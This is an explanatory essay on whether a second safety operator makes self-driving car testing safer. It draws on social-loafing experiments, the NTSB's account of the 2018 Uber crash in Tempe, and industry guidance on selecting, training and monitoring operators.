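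Two operators can miss the same failures even when neither influences the other. Suppose 90% of failures happen in daylight, when each operator misses 5% of them, and 10% happen in the dark, when each misses 55%. Each operator misses 10% overall. Both miss 0.25% of the daylight failures and about 30% of those in the dark, which comes to 3.25% of all failures. Nearly all of these shared misses happen in the dark, and the total is more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying the two operators' overall miss rates.

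Fatigue has a similar effect if both people started work at the same time. Shared trust in the car may be the hardest cause to remove. Two operators who have watched the car stop correctly for six months will both be slow to believe that it is about to hit something.

Dividing the work can make it less likely that both operators miss the same hazard, because they use different evidence. A pedestrian in dark clothes is hard to see through the windscreen but may be obvious on a lidar display, since lidar does not depend on daylight. If both operators watch the road, they lose this advantage.

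Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known case against simply adding people. His *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines whether adding guards after the attacks of September 2001 would make nuclear plants safer. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's three reasons for doubt and tests them in a computer simulation.

Adding a second operator can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every component at once. A second engine protects an aircraft against engine failure, but it could also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. An extra guard might secretly work for the attackers. In a test car, two operators might get into an argument and both take their eyes off the road.

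Sagan also warned of social shirking, where people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. A related effect is pluralistic ignorance, where people in an unclear situation see that nobody else seems worried and conclude that nothing is wrong. This could easily happen in a test car. The second operator sees a stopped truck ahead, notices that the driver seems calm, and assumes the driver is dealing with it. The driver takes the second operator's silence to mean that the truck is on the display.

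Sagan's remaining worry was overcompensation, in which extra protection encourages an organisation to take bigger risks. A developer might put less mature software on the road because two people are aboard.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, common-mode errors could make additional guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from these errors, while overcompensation did no harm by itself but made the system more vulnerable to them. The result depends on his assumptions, especially that more guards are harder to screen and control, which hardly applies to adding one colleague to a car.

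Sagan's critics accepted the mechanisms but doubted that they were strong enough to cancel the benefit. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that they prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. George Apostolakis questioned whether guards count as redundant at all, since one guard cannot necessarily do everything the job requires. His objection also applies to a test car. A second operator without a brake can help notice a failure but cannot stop the car, so the multiplication above applies only to noticing failures.

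### How sharing a task reduces effort

Social loafing is people's tendency to put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Psychologists first demonstrated it with physical tasks, in which people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. It also affects watching. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, cites an experiment by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

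Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), tested whether loafing could cancel the benefit of a second person watching an automated system. They recruited 36 people, all but one of them students, for a simulated shift in a chemical plant's control room. Each person had three jobs at once: working out orders for chemicals by mental arithmetic, opening and closing valves to change the coolant, and monitoring an automatic system that diagnosed each reaction chamber's state and chose a response.

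To check a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings and compare them with what the system reported. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon replaced it. The system made 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes and got every one right, although the researchers had told participants it was reliable but not perfect. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

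In half the design, participants worked alone. In the other half, each participant met a partner, who would do the monitoring task at the same time at the next desk, and learned that only the team's result would count. A partition stood between the desks, and the researchers told participants not to talk.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses. People with a partner each checked an average of 84.56, a statistically significant drop. Pairs averaged 125.00 when a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had checked it. This was more than people working alone checked, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .18), meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 18% of such experiments.

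The averages also allow a comparison with what redundancy should have achieved.

| Arrangement | Share of checks missed |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 22% |
| One member of a pair | 41% |
| The pair together | 13% |
| Two unrelated people, each making a lone worker's effort | 5% |
| Two unrelated people, each making a pair member's effort | 17% |

The first three rows come from the experiment, and the other two from multiplying miss rates. People working alone missed 22% of the checks. If partners had worked as hard, and their misses had been unrelated, pairs would have missed about 5%. They actually missed 13%, so loafing removed roughly half of the improvement a second person could have brought. Pairs missed slightly fewer checks than the 17% their reduced effort would predict, so coinciding misses do not seem to have been the problem here.

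These calculations use averages as if all participants were alike and every check were equally easy to miss. The experiment was also small. If the two groups were the same size, there were only nine pairs, too few to conclude much from the difference between 13% and 17%.

Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the gain from human redundancy. The warning is fair, but a statistically insignificant difference in a small experiment does not prove that pairs had no advantage. On average, the pairs left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked than lone workers. A larger experiment might have confirmed a real, if disappointing, benefit.

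The change over time is more worrying for test cars, because their operators' shifts last hours. Pairs clearly outperformed lone workers in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less, and most of the pairs' lead disappeared. Yet both groups reported similar motivation, so asking operators whether they are trying hard may not reveal loafing.

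Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had found similar results for individuals in 2013. According to Cymek and colleagues, participants with a partner checked the automation less and were more likely to miss its failures. Participants working alone performed almost perfectly, which left pairs almost no room to do better, so the experiment could not show whether two people together outperform one.

Loafing can matter in larger groups even when it isn't severe. Sagan gave a theoretical example in which each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. According to Cymek and colleagues, crews of two or three still do better than one person in his example, but larger crews become worse. The same pattern appears with invented numbers. If one person catches 90% of failures and each additional person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people together catch about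 94%, four catch 91%, and five catch 83%. If each additional person instead lowers everyone's rate by 15% of its current value, the crew has to reach 11 people before it does worse than one. Two people do better than one in both versions, so Sagan's example doesn't count against adding a second operator.

If two operators are equally attentive and their misses are unrelated, the pair beats a lone operator as long as each partner's miss rate is below the square root of the lone operator's. Someone who misses one failure in 100 when working alone could become almost ten times as likely to miss one when working with a partner, and the pair would still do as well. A second operator therefore looks like a safe choice, but only while the misses stay unrelated.

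### A pilot and a co-pilot

The control-room partners had identical jobs, unlike the two people in a test car. Linda Skitka's experiment for NASA is closer to a test car in this respect. In it, 144 students used a simplified flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automatic aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone, but the students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges were always accurate.

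In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for duties such as navigation and radio calls. This resembles the arrangement in a test car, where one person has the controls and the other helps watch but also has paperwork.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compares crews of two with people working alone. The aid failed to announce six events during the session. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of them, and crews did no better than individuals. The aid also gave six false instructions, which the gauges contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of these, again with no significant difference between one person and two.

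Skitka also tried different instructions. Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's advice nor adding the word "Verify" to each message made a significant difference. Teaching them about the typical errors people make with automated aids reduced the number of false instructions they followed to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training. But this teaching did not help them notice events when the aid failed to announce them, which is closer to what happens when a car does not detect a pedestrian.

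The experiment does not show why the second person failed to help, because Skitka recorded the crew's errors but not how often each member looked at the instruments. The co-pilots may have made less effort, been too busy with the arithmetic, or noticed problems but failed to convince the pilot. Being too busy is a particular concern in test cars, because a second operator who records every event may have little attention left for the road.

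### How to keep both people working

People seem to loaf less when someone can tell what each of them did. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two further experiments with a similar task. Some participants worked alone, some worked in pairs and believed that only the team's performance would count, and some worked in pairs but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

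Participants working in pairs who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected feedback worked about as hard as people did alone, and two people again did better than one. This remedy takes little effort, since expecting feedback was enough to change how participants worked. It is also practical for developers, because their cars already record the drive.

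If partners' misses were unrelated, two people who each found 25% fewer failures than a lone worker would together still find more than that worker, unless the worker found about 89% or more. If a lone worker found 70% of failures, for example, the pair would find 77%. The pairs gained nothing, which suggests either that people working alone missed very little or that partners tended to miss the same failures.

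Effort also depends on what people think of their partner. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argued that a person's motivation in a redundant system depends on how reliable the other parts seem. In a document-checking experiment described in Cymek's 2024 article, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked the documents first, but not when the colleague was less reliable. A highly reliable safety operator may therefore make the second operator less careful.

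*Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot, as they might with a human colleague, by giving them circuit boards that the robot had already inspected. Even a lone safety operator in a test car shares the watching with a machine that is usually right, so a second operator may in effect be the third watcher.

Results are more encouraging when people take turns. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, participants searched images for rare targets in a task modelled on mammography. When the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, there was no sign of loafing, and teams searched longer and found more targets than people working alone. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent less time searching than the first, though teams still found more than individuals. But two inspectors who take turns together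 spend about twice as much time on each image, which a car crew cannot do because the hazard passes both people at the same moment.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks but made only about 1% of them fully independently. In most cases, the first nurse's information or behaviour had influenced the second nurse's check, and such checks did not significantly reduce errors. A company that requires two operators can likewise follow its own rule and still get little more than one person's judgement.

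Nurses are advised to check separately and then compare. Car crews have no time for that in an emergency, but they can keep their sources of information separate. If the second operator says what is on the display before checking the driver's reaction, the driver's calm cannot influence the report.

### From the control room to the car

Several differences suggest that loafing would be weaker in a test car. According to Cymek's 2024 review, people loaf more when their contributions duplicate one another and when nobody can assess each person's work individually. The two operators in a car have partly separate duties, and cameras can record what each does. The operators also know a mistake could kill someone, while the students in the control room had nothing comparable at stake.

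Two operators in a car can talk, which the Berlin experiment prevented. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* reports that in aviation, captains of the more effective crews voiced more of their plans and asked for more information. It is unclear how much the talking contributed to the crews' effectiveness, since good captains may both talk more and run better crews. But the finding supports Toyota's practice of constant conversation, provided the conversation is about the road. If the second operator says "pedestrian, right, the car has her" and the driver replies "seen", each learns what the other has noticed, and silence becomes a warning sign.

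Other differences point the other way. The students worked for 48 minutes, while safety drivers typically worked eight-hour shifts in 2018. Linda Onnasch, who worked with Cymek on the robot experiment, said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that motivation tends to fall much further in long routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The researchers also acknowledged that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, where people know someone is watching them, and Cymek called for tests with skilled workers in their usual jobs. The students also had a diagnosis to check every 20 seconds, while an operator who may wait weeks for a serious failure gets far less practice and has far less reason to believe that checking matters.

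No published experiment appears to have compared crews of one and two in a self-driving car. Crash records cannot easily replace such an experiment, because companies tend to assign two people to new software and one to software they already trust. If cars with two operators crashed more often, the software might be the cause.

A developer could run the comparison on a closed track by making cars fail on purpose and randomly assigning operators to work alone or in pairs. Airport security already does something similar when it inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. If lone operators missed 10% of the staged failures and pairs missed 5%, the developer would need about 430 failures for each crew size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same few operators supplied most of the data. A company that drives millions of test miles could stage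 that many.

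## The Tempe crash and the removal of the second operator

Uber's test programme in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of a developer that went from two operators to one. About five months after the change, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report's evidence supports the claim that removing the second operator made the testing more dangerous, but it is much harder to determine whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg.

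### Two jobs merged into one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber used the usual crew of two: a driver who watched the road, and an event tagger or co-pilot who recorded events on a laptop. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, the co-pilot also called out road signs, helped to navigate, talked to the base and looked for abnormal driving by the car.

In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It had fitted a tablet to the centre of the dashboard so that an operator could record an event with one or two touches while the car was moving. Uber told investigators that one person could now do both jobs, and that merging them was an operational decision that let it run more cars. At the time of the crash, it had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe.

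The tablet replaced only part of the co-pilot's work. The NTSB accepted that it simplified the recording, but a lone operator still had more to do than before, and now had to look away from the road to do it. There was also no longer a second person in the car who could notice a hazard or remind the operator to pay attention.

Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, suggested in a separate statement that Uber had become complacent and dropped the second operator because everything was going so well. This is his interpretation, as Uber gave other reasons, but it matches Koopman and Osyk's description of the temptation to relax supervision as the software improves.

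Rafaela Vasquez, the operator on the night of the crash, had joined Uber in June 2017. She trained for both roles and switched to working alone on 25 October. Her three weeks of training included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. By March she had completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had never disciplined her and gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue and intoxication as factors in the crash.

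### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of the route that evening and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing a wide, lit road away from any crosswalk. The table is based on the car's recorded data and the video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Held its lane | Looked down towards the centre console |
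| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, which it assumed would stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
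| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in its path, too late to steer around, and began suppressing braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path partly from its type and partly from its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. The software was also not designed to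 account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers.

Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or applying the brakes very abruptly, the software delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

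IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car alerted the driver as the suppression began. The NTSB's timeline puts the alert a second later, a fifth of a second before impact. The design therefore relied on the operator most during a second in which the car gave no warning.

### What the operator was doing

The in-car camera showed Vasquez looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. On the first lap, on the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 miles per hour to travel about a third of a mile.

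Her phone was in the console, out of the camera's view. Records from the video service showed that her account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet. But the camera had filmed her putting a phone in the console, and the tablet had recorded no input for 19 minutes. The human-factors specialist Marc Green reports in *Death By Uber 4* that she has also said she was reading work messages on Slack.

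The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing fits that explanation better than the vigilance decrement, because the show was already playing when the car reached a public road, before she had spent long enough monitoring the drive to tire of it.

### How long an attentive operator would have had

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The upper figure counts from the first radar detection, when the car was still coming out of a curve. Drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane, so the lower figure counts from the start of the straight road, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. An operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

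These figures seem conservative. The agency appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time remaining, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in that time at a constant speed. The car was roughly 72 feet from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact, and it needed about 68 feet to stop at the braking rate that police measured. An operator who had the brakes fully on by then might just have avoided her.

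But a safety operator also has to judge whether the car is about to brake, and the calculation allows no time for that. Suppose the car would normally have started braking gently, at 0.3 g, about 215 feet away, or about 3.4 seconds before impact. An operator who waited one second to be sure it wasn't braking, and took another to reach the pedal, would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, which is enough with 0.2 seconds to spare.

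Green concludes that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. In a reconstruction four days later, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet, but he was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, although investigators who visited at night found the road much brighter than it looks in the recording. An attentive operator would probably have stopped in time or hit her more slowly, which is close to how the NTSB puts it, but this is far from certain.

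### The safeguards that had already gone

The Volvo XC90 came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

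Uber had real technical reasons for switching the braking off, but its engineers solved both problems with Volvo's help within nine months of the crash. They moved Uber's radars to another frequency and set rules for which system's braking command took priority.

The company could also have seen what its operators were doing. Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. In these checks, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although under its rules, using a phone while operating a test car would lead to dismissal. Because supervisors checked so few recordings, we know only that at least 18 operators broke the policy, but that was enough for managers to see that the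 ban alone was not working. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did a safety manager's work.

A 2015 order from Arizona's governor allowed companies to test self-driving cars without applying for permission, provided that someone could direct the car if necessary. A second order, which took effect less than three weeks before the crash, required companies to submit a written statement before testing cars with nobody inside. A car with an operator aboard only had to follow the ordinary rules of the road. The state treated an operator's presence as a sufficient safeguard, whether or not the operator was paying attention. According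 to IEEE Spectrum, the committee that was supposed to oversee self-driving cars had met only twice, and state bodies had collected no safety data from the companies.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In November 2019, the NTSB criticised the state for changing nothing else, since other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application to test, including a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications.

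### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and reduced the redundancy that would have lowered the risk of testing. These findings concern how Uber tested and hold whether or not a second operator would have changed the outcome that night.

The extra work probably made little difference. Vasquez had last used the tablet more than 19 minutes before the crash, to record that the system had returned control to her, and she did not need to use it after that.

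A second operator might have seen Herzberg and shouted. But the job had included laptop work, so the second operator had never watched the road full-time. One of the job's duties was to spot abnormal driving, and the car drove normally for most of the six seconds before impact. It held its lane and speed, then slowed slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction. A person could recognise its failure to brake for Herzberg only by looking at the road.

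Even a co-pilot who was looking up would have had very little time. Suppose Vasquez needed one second to understand a warning and another to get her foot on the brake, as in the earlier example of the stopped truck. To stop the car, she had to be braking fully about 1.2 seconds before impact, so she needed the warning at least 3.2 seconds before impact. The car entered the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, which left the co-pilot 0.7 seconds to notice Herzberg, realise that the car would not brake and call out. The agency's more cautious figures leave no time for this.

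Even if a co-pilot had called out only 2.7 seconds before impact, Vasquez could have slowed the car to about 25 miles per hour, and pedestrians are much more likely to survive a collision at that speed than at 39.

A better argument for the second operator is that Vasquez might never have been looking at the phone, since she would have had to stream a show for some 40 minutes beside a colleague. Uber encouraged operators to report rule-breaking by their peers, but that policy became much less effective once no colleague was in the car to see it.

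It is hard to know how well this deterrent worked. The 18 violations cover roughly six months of two-person crews and four months of lone operators, and they are not broken down by crew size. Even if they were, more violations among pairs might mean that pairs behaved worse, or only that partners reported each other.

A second operator would therefore probably have made the crash less likely, mostly by making it harder to ignore the road, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The report doesn't establish that a second operator would have prevented the death. The evidence is stronger for restoring Volvo's braking, which was at least simulated and tested under similar conditions.

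### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December, it used a one-mile loop and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. Hard braking from that speed takes about a third of the distance it takes from 43 miles per hour.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
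| People in the car | One | Two, renamed mission specialists |
| Recording events | The lone operator | The person in the passenger seat, who also served as a redundant monitor of the road and the system |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor |
| Longest time driving | 10 hours, with a break required after 4.5 | 4 hours per shift, with a break required after 2 |
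| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while the car drove itself | On |
| Hard braking when a crash was unavoidable | No | Yes |

Uber also changed the software so that it no longer suppressed braking or discarded an object's earlier positions. In the company's own simulation, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

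Uber made watching the road an explicit part of the second operator's job and trained both employees to communicate with each other. But the second operator still had to record events on the tablet, and the attention camera monitored only the driver's seat. The second operator therefore had a shared task and little individual checking, conditions that encourage social loafing. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the failures of oversight. Because Uber made all these changes at once, and its cars drove slowly on a very short loop, its later record could not have shown which changes mattered.

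Pennsylvania went further than Arizona. Its July 2018 guidance called for a second person in the front of any car tested above 25 miles per hour, unless the company gave a lone operator enhanced training. Officials said the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and in 2019 all six used two operators. Uber was using two even though it tested at 25 miles per hour, a speed at which one was enough under the guidance.

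### Who took the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed contributing factors at Uber, including poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

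Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed amount. The criminal case went to prosecutors in Yavapai County because those in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but she did not explain why. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later, though a poor safety culture isn't in itself a crime.

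The case against Vasquez, the operator, then returned to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have stopped in time.

Green argues that Vasquez should not have been charged, and that the agency's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The agency explains at length that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines and that Uber put Vasquez in that position, then names her as the probable cause. He thinks investigators tend to blame whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident. He would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent it. By that standard, Uber is far more to blame than Vasquez, since it had months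 to plan its testing and, he notes, one of its engineers had raised concerns days before the crash. He also assigns much of the responsibility to Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass.

His point about Uber is persuasive, but he takes the defence of Vasquez too far. He is right that nobody can concentrate perfectly through 73 laps of the same route. That doesn't make streaming a television show inevitable, because putting a phone away is much easier than stopping the mind from wandering. He also faults the car for failing to request a takeover in good time, as a Level 3 system should, though Uber's operators had instructions to watch continuously and intervene without being asked. The line about complacency that he quotes as the agency's own view comes from Landsberg's separate statement.

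Before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described the wider pattern, which she calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. She developed the idea from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the machines and organisations around them.

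Elish's idea fits Tempe only in part. It concerns people who are blamed despite having little control, and Vasquez had a working brake pedal and knew about the phone ban. But she did not decide to switch off Volvo's braking, suppress the software's own braking for a second, leave the recordings unwatched or take her colleague out of the car. Uber reached a settlement and lost its Arizona programme because of those decisions, but nobody who made them was criminally charged.

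## How operators are selected, trained and watched

Uber trained Vasquez for three weeks and fitted a camera facing her seat, but largely trusted her to behave well on her own. Most of the detailed guidance on safety operators was written after the Tempe crash. It covers hiring, training, and supervision during the shift, where Uber failed most clearly.

### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

SAE International has had a standard for road tests, J3018, since 2015. According to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the original version largely ignored the operator. The fullest public guidance is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), written by an industry group within an SAE affiliate. SAE International (2020) incorporated the consortium's advice when it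 revised J3018 as *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. Both documents are voluntary. The revised J3018, which is still active, covers test cars at Levels 3 to 5, while the consortium's document covers only Levels 4 and 5.

California's rules are binding, and the state approved a new version on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a test driver must monitor the traffic, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated driving system's decisions.

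California's permit for supervised testing requires one test driver. The consortium recommends at least two people during "early-stage" testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while a colleague monitors the system. It defines early-stage using a term from American defence procurement that means demonstrating a prototype in real operating conditions. This definition has no clear end point, so companies must decide for themselves when one person is enough.

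The consortium would have two people in the car while the software is immature and may allow one later. This seems at odds with Koopman and Osyk's warning against relaxing supervision as the software improves. The consortium does acknowledge the problem. It says that monitoring the operator's attention may become more important as the technology matures, which in effect means replacing the second person with a camera.

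In *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022), Waymo researchers Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues found a similar weakness in J3018, which suggests that operators of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. They accept that this may be true of learning the system's technical limits. But they warn against applying the same reasoning to fatigue and complacency, because a late-stage car gives its operator less to do.

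### From hiring to the first road test

The consortium wants candidates to have held a licence for at least three years, with no serious driving offence in the last three. They take a driving test and a drug test, and the company checks their criminal record. Interviewers also look for people who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it, and who expect the car to fail.

Attitude probably helps less than the consortium hopes. In the experiment with dashboard-camera clips, observers who had been briefed beforehand still missed rare hazards.

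Training starts with ordinary driving, first in a classroom and then on a closed course, where trainees practise emergency stops and evasive manoeuvres. After passing a written and a practical test, they study the automated driving system. They learn what each sensor does well and badly, so they can adjust their trust as conditions change.

Back on the track, actors play out scripted scenes that the car is known to handle, so that trainees learn how it normally behaves. Instructors then deliberately degrade the system or give it a situation beyond its abilities, so that the trainee has to intervene. This is called fault injection. A simulator can stage faults too dangerous for the track. Trainees must pass another written test and a track assessment before they go on public roads, where an experienced operator supervises them. Some begin as the co-driver.

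Fault injection is probably the most valuable part of this training, because people take over about a second faster the second time they do it. But a trainee on a track knows that a fault is coming, so the exercise is much better practice for taking over than for staying alert when nothing is happening. The consortium forbids fault injection on public roads, so a company cannot use it to measure how often its operators miss a failure after weeks of uneventful traffic.

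### On the road

Before each shift, managers brief the crew on software updates, known weaknesses and the route, and check that everyone is rested. The briefing matters because an update can introduce faults that an operator has never seen. The consortium bans personal phones for the driver, and for the co-driver while the car is driving itself. It also wants the crew to talk only about the safe operation of the car.

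The operator sits with hands on or near the wheel and a foot near the brake. A Waymo operator can switch to manual driving by pressing a button, steering, braking or accelerating, so if a pothole jolts the operator's foot against the accelerator, the system may switch off. If the operator doesn't notice, nobody is driving. Requiring more force would prevent some accidental switches but delay deliberate takeovers.

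Favaro and colleagues propose two alerts. The car gives the first as soon as control changes. If the operator does nothing, it gives a second, and if the operator still doesn't respond, it can notify support staff. The software can skip the second alert in an emergency, when another noise might distract an operator who is already braking.

The consortium's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the software. It found no settled research on how long operators' shifts should be and points to limits in other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for truckers carrying cargo. Those limits are a doubtful guide, since operators, unlike truckers, spend most of their time monitoring rather than driving, and Greenlee's participants lost much of their alertness within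 20 minutes.

After each trip, the crew reports every unplanned intervention to the engineers. Operators who break a rule, perform badly or have been away for a long time may have to repeat some or all of their training. Under Waymo's plan, operators who are repeatedly tired have their schedule reviewed or get further training, and their employer can suspend them from test cars if that doesn't work. The employer is usually an outside transport company, so Waymo depends on a contractor to carry out much of the plan.

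### Waymo's plan for tired operators

In 2012 and 2013, Waymo let Google employees from outside the project use a system that drove on freeways but needed constant supervision. The employees had two hours of training and knew that a camera was filming them. Some used their phones or took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and a few fell asleep. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point. Waymo gives this as one reason it decided to build a car that needs no human driver.

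Careless behaviour appeared in 66% of drives longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15 minutes. Longer drives give people more chances to do something careless, so these figures do not by themselves show that attention declines over time. If 11% of ten-minute drives contained careless behaviour and the rate stayed constant, about 65% of 90-minute drives would contain it. The figures do show how quickly ordinary employees came to trust a system they had been told was experimental.

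*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) contains 20 measures for professional operators. They mostly address unintended lapses caused by poor sleep or long, monotonous watching, and do not directly address deliberate distraction such as streaming a show.

Some measures are meant to prevent fatigue. Operators learn about sleep, and employers who need to change a shift move it later rather than earlier, which is easier on the body. Tired operators can do work off the road instead of driving.

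To detect fatigue, operators rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume work. A score of six or more suggests that they should consider a break. The score does not count towards their performance evaluation, since that would encourage them to overstate their alertness. Self-ratings are still weak evidence, because vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy.

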